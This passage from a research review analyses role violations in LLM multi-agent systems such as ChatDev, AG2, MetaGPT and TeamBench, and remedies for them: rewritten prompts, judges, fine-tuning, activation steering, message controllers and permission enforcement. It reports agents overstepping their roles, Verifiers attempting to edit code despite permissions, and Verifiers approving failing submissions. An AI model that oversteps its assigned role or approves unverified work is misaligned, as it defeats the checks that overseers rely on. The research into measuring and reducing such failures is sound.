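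The researchers conclude that weak prompts alone don't explain echoing. But all three versions of the prompt shared other confusing instructions. They told the customer agent, "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which sounds more like an instruction for the hotel. They also told it to book on behalf of a human. When a customer agent wrote that it had saved an offer "for you", it may have mistaken the hotel agent for its own client. That would still be a serious confusion of roles, but a clearer prompt might prevent it.

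Structured responses worked better. Each time, the agent wrote a short description of its role in one field and then its message in another, and the system passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to an average of 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out Gemini because its models did not support tools and structured output together. Since Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rates, the 9% can't be compared directly with the 32.8% for reasoning models or the maximum of 70%. Some of the remaining cases may be false alarms.

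The researchers tried adding the role text to the agent's last message in the conversation history every few turns, but reminders placed there did not help. Agents copied them into their replies. One customer agent confirmed a reservation as a hotel clerk would, offered further help, and ended by stating that it was a customer agent. In the structured format, the agent states its role before it writes the message, so the statement can still influence the wording.

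### The numbers in "Agent Drift"

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures for much longer runs, but they come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows using what the paper calls the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. The paper describes these results as projected.

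The limitations section of Rath's paper is misleading. Rath writes there that the data come from enterprise applications in financial services and that the longest observation windows span 18 months, but elsewhere in the paper the months are simulated time.

A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't establish that real agents drift after 73 interactions. The very small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ. Rath's stability index, which is used to measure drift, combines 12 indicators, including how often humans have to intervene, so the finding that systems with a low index need more human intervention is partly circular. Only one of the 12 indicators, making up about 8% of the index, measures whether agents keep to their roles.

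### Why labels on whole traces miss drift

Longer traces would have MAST's role label more often even if agents didn't drift from their roles, because every extra turn is another chance to break one. A higher rate in longer traces is therefore not enough to show drift. Researchers need to know whether the risk per turn rises as a conversation goes on, but the label doesn't record when a violation happened.

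The judge in the echoing study makes part of this possible because it also returns the first out-of-role message. That is a small addition to a yes-or-no label, and MAST's annotator could in principle do the same. Knowing the first such message does not show whether the agent left its role once or stayed out of it, which would require a label for every turn.

Two studies from November 2026 label individual turns in larger teams. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) labeled 14,832 turns from 200 conversations as coherent or drifted, mainly using GPT-5.5. Each conversation had ten agents running on Qwen3-8B, and the conversations averaged about 74 turns. The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity with directions that represent the task, the agent's role and the current state of the work. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, coherent turns scored about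 0.80 and drifted turns about 0.43. The drop was almost the same for all three directions.

Agents that lost their roles in these teams had therefore usually lost track of the task too. This resembles the ChatDev runs on CodeLlama, where role violations occurred alongside many other failures. But the comparison doesn't show when drift begins, because it averages over all coherent turns and all drifted turns, regardless of when they occur.

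Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift as a breach of an agent's role in a single turn, and expect it to worsen in longer conversations and more varied teams. Their main experiments test only the effect of team variety. With role prompts alone, 69% to 73% of turns were consistent with the agent's role in teams of ten agents running on one model, compared with 64% to 67% in teams of twelve agents running on at least five kinds of model. Because these teams differed in size and in their mix of models, the drop is not evidence that longer conversations increase role drift.

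### From negotiation to a task pipeline

The findings on echoing may not carry over to ChatDev, whose agents work in a pipeline where each stage passes its result to the next. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish their setting from teams with shared goals and central coordination. A customer and a hotel have different goals, so the customer's agent fails its client if it adopts the hotel's aims. ChatDev's reviewer and programmer share the goal of producing working code, so a reviewer that rewrites the program breaks its role but still pursues that goal.

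The roles also differ in how closely they resemble what developers train models to do. A customer who wants to be served is almost the opposite of an assistant, whereas planning, writing code and reviewing are things assistants do for users. If echoing is common because of the customer role, it should be rarer in a software team. Overstepping could still be common there, because every agent would be able and inclined to do the others' work.

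A ChatDev agent gets a new phase prompt with each short chat, while a sales agent gets its role text only once, at the start of a continuous conversation. The total number of messages in a pipeline may therefore be a poor measure of how many messages have passed since an agent last received instructions.

CAMEL shows that cooperation alone does not prevent agents from swapping roles. Adding an explicit role field to every message worked in negotiations but seems to do less in cooperative teams. When Maliha and colleagues tried it there, the share of turns consistent with the agent's role rose by only about five percentage points.

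## How much did rewritten role prompts and changed workflows help?

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems they studied, AG2 and ChatDev. They tested one version of each with rewritten prompts and another with a new topology. The changed versions scored higher than the originals in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

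| System | Original | Rewritten prompts | New topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4 | 84.75 ± 1.94 | 89.75 ± 1.44 | 85.50 ± 1.18 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o | 84.25 ± 1.86 | 89.00 ± 1.38 | 88.83 ± 1.51 |
| ChatDev on ProgramDev-v0 | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev on HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025) proposed better role specifications and better orchestration in an earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, before MAST had its final form. They wanted to know whether the failures "could have easily been avoided". Their taxonomy then had 18 failure modes in four categories. They therefore didn't base their decision to work on roles on the later counts, in which role violations are among the rarest modes.

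### Checking the answer in AG2

The AG2 experiment used the two-agent MathChat set-up. The researchers drew 200 problems at random from GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school word problems altered to make models err. They ran each version six times on GPT-4 and six times on GPT-4o.

The rewritten prompt had a clearer structure and a new section on verification. Cemri and colleagues describe this kind of self-check as restating the solution, checking the conditions and looking for errors. It might well have caught the mistake in the concert problem, where AG2's assistant gave the size of an overestimate instead of the estimate the question asked for.

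The new topology replaced the pair with three agents. A Problem Solver reasons step by step without tools, a Coder writes and runs Python code to get the answer, and a Verifier reviews the discussion. Only the Verifier can end the conversation, and it either confirms an answer or asks for more debate.

Each AG2 percentage in the table covers 1,200 answers. On GPT-4, the original version got 1,017 right, the rewritten prompt 1,077 and the three-agent team 1,026. On GPT-4o, the numbers were 1,011, 1,068 and 1,066. Three of the four gains were about five points. Because the original was already right about 85% of the time, each of those three eliminated around 30% of the wrong answers.

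To check whether these gains could be chance, Cemri and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test, which for paired results works like this:

1. Pair each run of the new version with a run of the original and take the difference in score.
2. Rank the six differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce sums at least as lopsided.

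If the change had no effect, each of the six differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The two most lopsided patterns are six gains and six losses, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

Cemri and colleagues report p = 0.03 for both changes on GPT-4o, which means that the new version won in all six pairs. The p-value doesn't show how large the gain was, since six gains of half a point would give the same result as six gains of five points. It is also the lowest p-value six pairs can give, so no result from six pairs could be significant after the usual correction for making four comparisons, which requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less.

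The average scores are more informative here. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the six runs, each of the three larger gains is about five times its standard error, so random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain them.

The researchers report p = 0.4 for the three-agent team on GPT-4. With six pairs and no ties, the nearest possible values are 0.31 and 0.44, so the exact figure was probably 0.44. If so, the team lost at least one of the six comparisons. Its average gain was 0.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.4 to 2.9 if we again treat the ± figures as standard deviations. A gain as large as the rewritten prompt's five points is very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

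Repeating the same 200 problems doesn't show how well the result would carry over to other problems. Judging that requires knowing how many problems only the new version solved and how many only the old one did. Suppose that in a single run the new prompt solves ten more problems than the old one. If it gained ten and lost none, chance would be a very poor explanation (p = 0.002), but if it gained 20 and lost ten, p would be 0.10.

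Cemri and colleagues write that "refining prompts and defining clear agent roles can reduce failures", though they add that the effect depends on the model. The AG2 scores support the part about prompts much better than the part about roles. The three-agent team had the more sharply divided roles, yet it did no better than the rewritten prompt on GPT-4o and clearly worse on GPT-4. Even the successful prompt mostly told the agents to check their work, which could help whether or not any agent had been leaving its role.

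### New job descriptions for ChatDev

The ChatDev prompts were a more direct attempt to keep agents in their roles. Cemri and colleagues had noticed that the CPO sometimes took over the CEO's part by defining the product vision and making the final decisions alone. Their remedy drew on research into high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. In 1989, Roberts and Rousseau identified a strict hierarchy as one characteristic of these organisations. Cemri and colleagues argue that an agent that disobeys its role undermines this hierarchy, and that prompts and workflow could enforce it.

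The new CEO prompt gives the CEO authority to make the final decision and close the conversation, which the original did not reserve for the CEO. Cemri and colleagues describe the general rule as allowing only superior agents to finalise a conversation. This revision changed the rules as well as the wording. It is not always obvious which agent is superior, for example when a reviewer talks to a programmer.

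The organisational research doesn't clearly favour the CEO, either. The same list of characteristics includes deference to expertise, which Cemri and colleagues connect with a different failure, in which agents don't ask for clarification. ChatDev's CPO is the product expert, so in a discussion about what form a product should take, deference to expertise might mean letting the CPO decide.

The original prompt describes the tester's job in general terms as using the software as intended, designing test procedures, and writing and running test programs. The new version directs the tester to edge cases specific to the task, which are unusual but possible situations that a program has to handle. For a chess game, they might include castling or a move that would leave the player's own king in check.

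ChatDev's failures at writing chess games also show why the researchers wanted this change. They had asked for a two-player game that accepts standard chess notation such as "Qd4", but ChatDev produced one that required pairs of coordinates. In a ChatDev chess run, the verification agent checked only that the code compiled, without running the game or checking that it followed the rules of chess, and the finished program could accept malformed input.

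A tester that skips such checks could be neglecting its role, but the old prompt doesn't clearly require these particular checks. The new prompt can therefore improve the product by giving the tester a more demanding job, even if the tester had always followed the old one.

### A loop that ends with the CTO

ChatDev's original workflow moves from design to coding to testing without returning to an earlier phase. Cemri and colleagues changed it so that work could go back for another round. The process then ended only when the CTO agent confirmed that all reviews had been properly addressed, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

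The limit prevents an endless loop if the CTO never approves, but it also means a run can finish without the CTO's approval. Even an approved program may not work. In TeamBench, Verifiers with the final say approved almost half of the submissions that failed an automatic test.

More rounds do not always improve a program. In one ChatDev run, the task was to write a game like Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word. The programmer went through seven cycles of discussion with the CTO and other agents without updating its first version of the code. The game worked, but it had only five words to guess. A CTO that insisted on changes might have helped, but an eighth cycle of the same kind probably wouldn't have.

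### Three more programs, then five

Cemri and colleagues tested ChatDev on two benchmarks. ProgramDev-v0, which they wrote themselves, has 32 tasks, from a chess game to a body mass index calculator. HumanEval, which OpenAI published, has 164 short Python functions to complete.

On ProgramDev-v0, the original ChatDev solved eight of the 32 tasks, the version with rewritten prompts solved 11 and the version with the loop solved 13. The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points are therefore three tasks and five tasks. On HumanEval, the original's score corresponds to 147 solved problems, and the two changes added about one problem and three problems. (The 90.3% for the rewritten prompts doesn't match any whole number out of 164. The nearest is 148, which would be 90.2%.)

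The ChatDev scores have no ± figures, and nearly all of them match whole numbers of tasks, so the researchers apparently ran each version once. They report no significance test for ChatDev, but the ProgramDev-v0 counts are enough for a rough one. Fisher's exact test, which treats the tasks for each version as separate samples, gives p = 0.58 for the prompts and p = 0.29 for the loop. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly −13 to +32 points for the prompts and −7 to +38 for the loop.

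Since every version attempted the same 32 tasks, a better test would compare two versions using only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. The published totals don't identify those tasks, but they limit how strong the result could be.

| Change | Best case | p | With one task lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | 3 gained, 0 lost | 0.25 | 4 gained, 1 lost | 0.38 |
| Loop | 5 gained, 0 lost | 0.06 | 6 gained, 1 lost | 0.13 |

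Neither gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, even in the best case. A study with separate samples would need about 140 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15.6 points, and about 370 for a gain of 9.4 points.

The loop looks somewhat better if HumanEval is included. Over the two benchmarks, it solved eight more tasks than the original. A combined test would give p < 0.05 if the loop failed at most two tasks that the original had solved, and would narrowly miss that threshold if it failed three. The rewritten prompts solved only about four more tasks than the original, which would not be enough for p < 0.05 even if they failed none that the original had solved.

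Rerunning ChatDev without changes might shift its results by as much as some of these gains. When Luan and colleagues reran failed web tasks on other multi-agent systems, about a third of the failures did not recur. If ChatDev's failures were equally unstable, a second run of the unmodified system would succeed on about eight of the 24 ProgramDev-v0 tasks it failed, though it might fail some of the eight it completed. Cemri and colleagues also report a 33.33% success rate for unmodified ChatDev on ProgramDev, which fits ten of 30 tasks in a different version of the benchmark. That is 8.3 points above the 25% in this experiment, with no change to the prompts.

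The original failed only about 17 HumanEval problems, which left little room for improvement, so the small gains there do not show that the changes work only on larger programs. The loop reduced failures by about 18% on HumanEval and 21% on ProgramDev-v0. AG2's rewritten prompt on GPT-4 reduced errors by more, 33%, although its gain in percentage points was only a third of the loop's gain on ProgramDev-v0.

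### Which of the changes mattered?

Suppose the ChatDev gains are real. They could still have come from several things that the researchers changed together.

| Change | Version | How it could help even if no agent had left its role |
|---|---|---|
| Role wording | Rewritten prompts | More specific instructions for each job |
| The CEO's authority to end a discussion | Rewritten prompts | More time to discuss requirements |
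| Edge-case testing | Rewritten prompts | The tester finds more bugs |
| The CTO's approval | Loop | One more check on the program |
| Extra rounds | Loop | More opportunities to repair the code |

The prompt gain most likely came from the tester's new instructions, which concern whether the finished program works. The benchmark measures the same thing. The CEO's authority matters mainly in the early discussion with the CPO about what form the product should take. HumanEval tasks already specify a function, so the CEO and CPO have little to decide.

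Any improvement from the loop could be due to the agents having more attempts. A fair comparison would give the original ChatDev the same number of extra rounds without requiring the CTO's approval, or the same number of model calls to use in some other way. It would also need a fixed rule for choosing the final program, since extra attempts help only if the system can identify a better program.

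That comparison should also include a single agent with the loop's budget. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat multi-agent workflows, at much lower cost. If the single agent did as well as the loop, ChatDev's division of authority would explain little of the improvement.

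If the looped version also used the rewritten prompts, the loop itself added only two tasks on ProgramDev-v0, raising the total from 11 to 13.

AG2's new topology and both ChatDev changes all reserve some decision to stop for a particular agent. This may be useful, but the experiments give no sign that it is essential. On GPT-4, AG2's rewritten prompt gained five points with the original two agents, while the new topology, in which only the Verifier could decide to stop, gained less than one point.

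To separate the effects, researchers would need to test each ChatDev change alone, and preferably in combination too. Even those tests would be of little use with 32 tasks and one run each, because a single change is likely to have a smaller effect than all the changes together.

### Were there fewer role violations?

The scores count solved tasks, so they can't show whether agents kept to their roles more often. To check this, Cemri and colleagues had their LLM annotator label the failure modes in both systems before and after each change, and charted the results. This was sensible, since a change could reduce one kind of failure and increase another without affecting the score.

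ChatDev probably had very few role violations (mode 1.2) to reduce. In the 30 or so ordinary ChatDev runs on GPT-4o that Cemri and colleagues analysed elsewhere, o1 marked none. With none in 30 runs, the true rate of such labels is unlikely to be above about 10%, or three runs in 32. A fall from two labels to none could easily be chance or a couple of false alarms, even though it would look on a chart as if the problem had been eliminated.

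Given the same figures, better role adherence is unlikely to explain the whole ChatDev gain. Even if violations occurred in three of every 32 runs, better adherence could account for three more solved tasks only if the new prompts prevented every violation and each violation was the only reason its run failed. However, other ChatDev studies found much higher rates of overstepping, which suggests that o1 may have missed violations.

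The new prompts also changed what counts as a violation, which makes a before-and-after count of mode 1.2 hard to interpret. The original prompts let the CPO close a discussion once both agents agreed, but the new ones reserve this for the CEO. The original prompts also let the reviewer fix bugs, while the new ones limit it to identifying problems and suggesting improvements. An annotator that compares each run with its own prompts could therefore find more violations after the rewrite even if the agents behaved as before.

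A better comparison would apply the same role rules to both versions. For example, the annotator could count how often the CPO ends a discussion before the CEO agrees, and how often the reviewer rewrites the program, regardless of what the prompts allowed. Later studies of remedies measure overstepping more directly.

### Small gains and a large conclusion

Cemri and colleagues describe their ChatDev results in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the first version of the paper, they write that the changes were "successful in improving the performance" but "do not constitute substantial improvements". Elsewhere they report the larger gain, from the looped version, as "+15.6%", which is a difference in percentage points. The looped version solved five more tasks than the original, an increase of 62.5%.

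The same gains also support the argument that many failures come from a system's design and not only from the limits of its model, because results improved while the model stayed the same. They have also been used to support the argument that simple design changes aren't enough. Both can be true if some failures caused by design are easy to fix and others aren't.

The AG2 results are good evidence for the argument about design. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored almost the same with the original prompt, and each gained about five points from the rewritten one. But the model still mattered, because the three-agent team helped GPT-4o and made no clear difference to GPT-4.

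The argument that simple changes are insufficient is also sound if it is limited to these versions. The best version of ChatDev still failed 19 of 32 fairly ordinary programming tasks. Allowing for the small sample, its true success rate on such tasks was probably between 26% and 58%, which is too low to rely on it for working software, whether or not the loop helped.

Cemri and colleagues go further and call for "structural" strategies in place of "tactical" ones. Tactical changes include better prompts, a different topology and better management of the conversation. The structural strategies they propose include:

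- stronger verification, adapted to the subject matter
- standard message formats, so that agents depend less on free text
- confidence estimates, so that an agent acts only when it is sure enough and otherwise gathers more information
- better management of memory and of the state of the work
- training agents for their roles with reinforcement learning, which rewards useful actions

Neither case study tested a full version of any of these strategies, so their results can't show that structural changes work better. The line between tactical and structural strategies is also unclear. Cemri and colleagues count topology as tactical but describe ChatDev's loop as a fundamental change to its topology. They also count an agent checking its own work as tactical but comprehensive verification as structural.

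The failure taxonomy doesn't fully settle which remedy to try, either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* points out that a developer can't tell from a system's design alone which of MAST's 14 failure modes it is most likely to have. The developer would first need to label some of the system's runs. For ChatDev on GPT-4o, those labels would probably have led the developer to work on something other than roles.

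Clearer roles could still help, because the ChatDev experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit and AG2's original pair of agents had little opportunity to take over each other's work. In the strongest result of the two studies, adding structure and a verification section to AG2's prompt reduced errors on grade-school mathematics by about 30% with both models.

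## What reduces role violations themselves?

Cemri and colleagues' experiments with new prompts and workflows could not show whether agents kept to their roles more often. Yang and colleagues measured this directly, comparing four remedies on the 1,200 software descriptions in SRDD: examples in the prompt, a judge that can trigger a second draft, fine-tuning, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text. They applied these only to the roles whose agents had often overstepped in their SWE-Dev run, three in ChatDev and two in MetaGPT.

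The table gives the share of tasks with overstepping, followed by the average time and number of tokens (the text fragments that models read and write) per task.

| Remedy | ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B | Time, tokens | MetaGPT on Llama-3.1-8B | Time, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 341 s, 37,700 | 25.33% | 499 s, 47,800 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 294 s, 31,900 | 18.75% | 453 s, 42,400 |
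| Judge and second draft | 15.25% | 461 s, 51,300 | 15.33% | 531 s, 54,200 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 228 s, 26,100 | 19.33% | 361 s, 37,900 |
| Steering | 7.75% | 211 s, 24,300 | 7.83% | 319 s, 29,300 |

### Two examples or a second draft

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the end of the role prompt, with an instruction to stay within the role's responsibilities and two example responses from other tasks, one that did so and one that overstepped. In ChatDev, this cut the number of affected tasks by 39% and the number of overstepping trajectories by 61%, from 987 to 389. The average number of these trajectories per affected task fell from 1.9 to about 1.25, so agents also repeated the violation less often within a task. Although the prompts were longer, the runs used fewer tokens, probably because agents did less of each other's work.

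The judge works on finished responses:

1. The agent writes its response as usual.
2. GPT-4o reads it alongside all the role definitions and decides whether the agent overstepped.
3. If so, GPT-4o summarises what the agent did wrong.
4. The agent receives its original prompt again, with its first response and the summary, and writes a new response.

In ChatDev this took about 35% more time and tokens than doing nothing, because the system has to write the faulty draft, judge it and write a new one. In MetaGPT it took 7% more time and 13% more tokens.

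GPT-4o also did the final scoring, using the same criteria, so it should have caught nearly every violation in the first drafts. If each agent could revise only once, most of the remaining violations came from agents that overstepped again in their second drafts. The number of overstepping trajectories fell from 987 to 257 in ChatDev and from 423 to 203 in MetaGPT. This suggests that these small models repeated the violation roughly a quarter to half of the time, even after reading a description of it. The estimate is rough because preventing one violation may also prevent later ones.

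Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each role on 800 responses in which that role had behaved properly. This worked well in ChatDev, but in MetaGPT it worked no better than the two examples. The overstepping results cover only one model per system, so the difference between the systems could come from the roles or from the models.

### Steering the model while it writes

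Yang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering, had the lowest rate of the four in both systems. It relies on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. Each role needs its own steering vector and detector.

To get the steering vector, the researchers give the model the same piece of work twice, once with the role text and once without. They record the activation h at the last token in one chosen layer, take the difference, and average it over N pieces of work:

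v = (1/N) Σₙ (hₙ with role text − hₙ without role text)

The vector v is the average change that the role text causes in that layer. It may include effects on tone and wording as well as on what the agent is willing to do.

The detector estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on activations from past responses, half of which overstepped. The detector is linear, so it only multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds the results, which takes almost no time.

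While the agent writes, the system reads the current activation at every token, calculates p and replaces h with

h′ = h + α p v.

The constant α sets the overall strength. For Qwen, the researchers used layer 18 and α = 1.2. With these settings, the system adds 0.12v when p is 0.1, which changes little, and 1.08v when p is 0.9, which roughly repeats the effect of the role text.

ChatDev's reviewer, which had rewritten the program about cultural facts, stayed in its role when steered. It pointed out that the program only printed a greeting, and it told the programmer what to add. When the researchers ran the detector on the original, unsteered response, p began to rise before the reviewer had written any code. This is encouraging because they had trained the detector only on the ends of finished responses, so it might not have worked halfway through one.

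The detector seems to matter less for the overstepping rate than the vector does. When Yang and colleagues dropped the detector and added the vector at full strength to every token, overstepping fell further, to 5.92% of tasks in ChatDev and 6.75% in MetaGPT, but the agents sometimes produced meaningless text. GPT-4o was told to ignore quality, and an agent that writes nonsense isn't doing another agent's job, so some of the extra reduction may come from nonsense that counted as good behaviour. A version that applied full steering only when p passed 0.5 had rates of 9.83% and 10.50%.

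Steering also takes less memory and computation to prepare than fine-tuning. For each role on Qwen, steering needed 16.4 GB of memory at its peak and about 43 quadrillion calculations, compared with 45.3 GB and 374 quadrillion for fine-tuning. But steering requires access to the model's activations, so developers can't use it on commercial models that they can reach only by sending text.

### What does the regulariser add?

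In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned ChatDev's CEO and CPO agents with an additional training term based on role clarity. They had Qwen2.5-7B run ChatDev on tasks from SWE-Dev's training set, then used rejection sampling, keeping only the conversations whose end marker indicated that both agents had followed their roles and the required format.

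They trained on the remaining conversations with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights φ₀ alone and learns a small correction:

φ = φ₀ + BA

The researchers gave B 16 columns and A 16 rows. For a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, B and A together have 128,000 numbers to learn instead of 16 million. After training, developers can add BA to the original weights, so the agent writes as fast as before. The CEO and the CPO then each need their own copy of the model, but they can share one if the system keeps each agent's BA separate from the original weights.

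Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to the text of the good conversations. Zhou and colleagues added a regulariser, a penalty that pushes training towards some other desirable property:

total loss = text loss + λ × [−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ]

In the role clarity matrix, pᵢᵢ is the share of agent i's similarity that goes to its own role text. The number of agents is n, and λ weights the penalty. If the CEO's share is 0.73 and the CPO's is 0.95, the bracket equals about 0.18. It would be zero if both shares were 1.

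The researchers also trained without the penalty, which shows what the penalty contributed. The table gives overstepping rates on the 500 SWE-Dev test cases under the strict rule for the end marker.

| Agents trained | Qwen, with regulariser | Qwen, without | Llama, with regulariser | Llama, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 46.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| CEO only | 40.6% | 41.0% | 0.65% | 0.9% |
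| CPO only | 18.0% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| Both | 8.4% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on selected conversations accounts for nearly all of the reduction in role violations. With both agents trained, Qwen overstepped in 42 cases with the regulariser and 53 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24, treating the cases as separate samples). Llama overstepped in one case with the regulariser and none without it. The regulariser's largest advantage was five points, when only Qwen's CPO was trained, which shrinks to 3.4 points under the relaxed rule.

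The regulariser raised the role clarity score from 0.53 to 0.91 for Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Llama. Without it, the scores ended at 0.52 and 0.53. The training procedure may explain why the score rose so much while conduct barely changed. The conversations in the training data are already written, so the regulariser can only change how the model represents those messages, not reward it for writing better ones. It moves the model's vector for the CEO's words closer to its vector for the CEO's role text. The published algorithm then calculates the score with the trained model. A fairer test would use a model without this training to compare the new messages with the role texts.

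The overstepping rates have a similar weakness, because Zhou and colleagues apparently also used the end marker to detect overstepping. The agents may therefore partly have learned to close a chat in the approved way. Switching between the strict and the relaxed rule changed Qwen's rate by 20.6 points before training and by 0.6 points afterwards. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the agents' conduct improved too, since their fine-tuned ChatDev agents overstepped far less according to a judge that ignored formatting. Their description of the training mentions no regulariser, which is further evidence that fine-tuning works without one.

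Which agent to train depends on the model, so a developer who trains only one could easily choose the wrong one. For Qwen, training the CPO alone produced most of the improvement, whereas for Llama, training the CEO alone almost eliminated overstepping.

### New tasks, but the same roles

Both studies prepared their methods on SWE-Dev and also tested them on SRDD. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the overstepping rate on SRDD fell from 81.3% to 15.5% for Qwen and from 62.3% to zero for Llama, so the agents had not just memorised how to behave on particular tasks. But the CEO agent had the same role text, system and model in the test as in training.

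Neither study tested a vector, detector or fine-tuned model on a role it had not been prepared for. A developer who adds a security specialist to the team would have to collect examples of that agent's behavior and prepare the method again. Yang and colleagues ran 2,000 tasks to find enough responses in which agents overstepped their roles to use for steering. Such preparation is feasible for a fixed software team but not for a system that invents new roles for each request.

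The models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2024. Larger Qwen models overstepped their roles less in ChatDev even without a remedy, so the same methods would have fewer violations to prevent in those models.

Yang and colleagues counted overstepping only in the roles that received a remedy. If the reviewer overstepped less and the tester began doing the work the reviewer had stopped doing, the counts would not include the tester's overstepping.

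### Checking each message before the others see it

Maliha and colleagues tested a remedy called Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) on larger teams and a wider range of work, including business processes with permissions and approvals. ATC gives each role a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviour, and checks every message before it enters the shared conversation.

An encoder first turns the message into a vector z. ATC then measures four things:

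- how much of z lies outside the region of vectors that represents the agent's own role
- how much of it lies inside the regions of the other roles
- whether the message does something the role may not do, such as delegating work or approving a result
- whether it breaks the contract

The weighted sum of the four is the message's "role-drift energy". In a pilot analysis, it averaged 0.36 for messages that stayed in role and 1.47 for those that did not.

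To correct a message, ATC looks within the agent's own region for the vector z′ that minimises

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²,

where Q picks out the part of z′ that overlaps with other roles. The first term keeps the correction close to what the agent meant, and the second discourages overlap without forbidding it, since a planner and a verifier both have to reason about evidence. A language model then rewrites the message towards this target, and ATC checks it again. As ATC works on messages, it can also control commercial models, although the target can then influence the rewriting only through the wording of the request.

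In twelve-agent teams on the business tasks, 67.4% of turns were consistent with the agent's role when the agents had only role prompts. A fixed workflow raised this to 78.2% and ATC to 93.5%. Compared with prompts alone, ATC used 14% more tokens and took a third longer (32.4 seconds instead of 24.3). Drift energy also fell, but this is weaker evidence because the same measure determines what ATC corrects.

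It is hard to explain why consistency was still 82.9%, about 15 points higher than with prompts alone, when Maliha and colleagues switched off the rewriting. A controller that only measures messages should not change them, so this version must have done something else with the ones it flagged, or the comparison differed in some other way. The teams with only role prompts made 12.4 model calls per task, or about one per agent. Such short exchanges are little evidence of whether ATC would keep agents in their roles through a long conversation.

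### Taking away the means

With all of these remedies, the agent can still break its role. TeamBench, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses operating-system permissions to prevent some violations. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment that includes only the files and tools its role needs.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Read | No access | Read |
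| Program files | No access | Read and change | Read |
| Commands and tests | Cannot run | Can run | Cannot run |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Write |

No single agent can read the full requirements, change the program and approve the result. The Executor has only a short brief, so the Planner must tell it whatever else it needs to know. If the Verifier tries to change the program, it gets an error message and the file stays unchanged.

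The researchers planned 150 runs for each of three conditions, using the same tasks and models. In the 150 runs where only prompts set the roles, Verifiers often tried to edit the code. Agents in those runs shared their tools and message history, while the enforced condition gave each role separate tools and message history.

| | Prompt only (150 runs) | Enforced (148 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's attempts to edit the code | 256 | 72 |
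| Cases of the Executor making plans | 261 | 416 |
| Turns with a violation in the average run | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Runs that passed the final test | 42.7% | 40.5% |

Enforcement cut the Verifier's attempts by 72%, and the remaining 72 attempts did no harm because they could not succeed. But the overall violation rate hardly changed because the Executor made plans 59% more often. File permissions can't stop an agent from planning, since planning only requires generating text. The Executor may also have had little choice but to plan. In a separate analysis, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the critical details in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's tool use.

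Whether enforcement reduced role violations therefore depends on whether the Executor's planning counts as one. In their comparison with MAST, Kim and colleagues match mode 1.2 to a Verifier that changes code, a Planner that writes code and an Executor that approves its own work, but not to an Executor that plans. On that reading, the most frequent violation became much rarer, and the increase in Executor planning is not an increase in role violations. I find this reading more convincing than one based on the nearly equal overall rates, because the Executor's brief was so short.

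The experiment doesn't show whether the permissions or the separate histories made the difference. A Verifier that can't see the Executor's edits may be less likely to imitate them. The third condition, enforced permissions with a shared history, could have shown which mattered, but a usage quota problem removed 48 of the 50 runs on Gemini-3 Flash. The remaining runs had violations in 8.9% of turns. That would fit the idea that a shared history makes violations more likely, but almost all of these runs used the other two models.

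Enforcement made no clear difference to success. The 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect of several points in either direction.

Permissions also can't make an agent do its duty. The Verifiers that approved 49.4% of failing submissions, in Kim and colleagues' experiment with mixed teams, were working under enforced roles. In 942 of that experiment's 2,025 runs there was no valid verdict at all, sometimes because of technical errors or time limits. The restrictions may be partly to blame for the bad approvals, since a Verifier that can't run tests has to trust the Executor's logs. When people took the three roles in a small pilot, the human Verifiers approved all 11 submissions, and none passed every check. (Part of the test environment was missing when the researchers graded these, so some may have been better than they look.)

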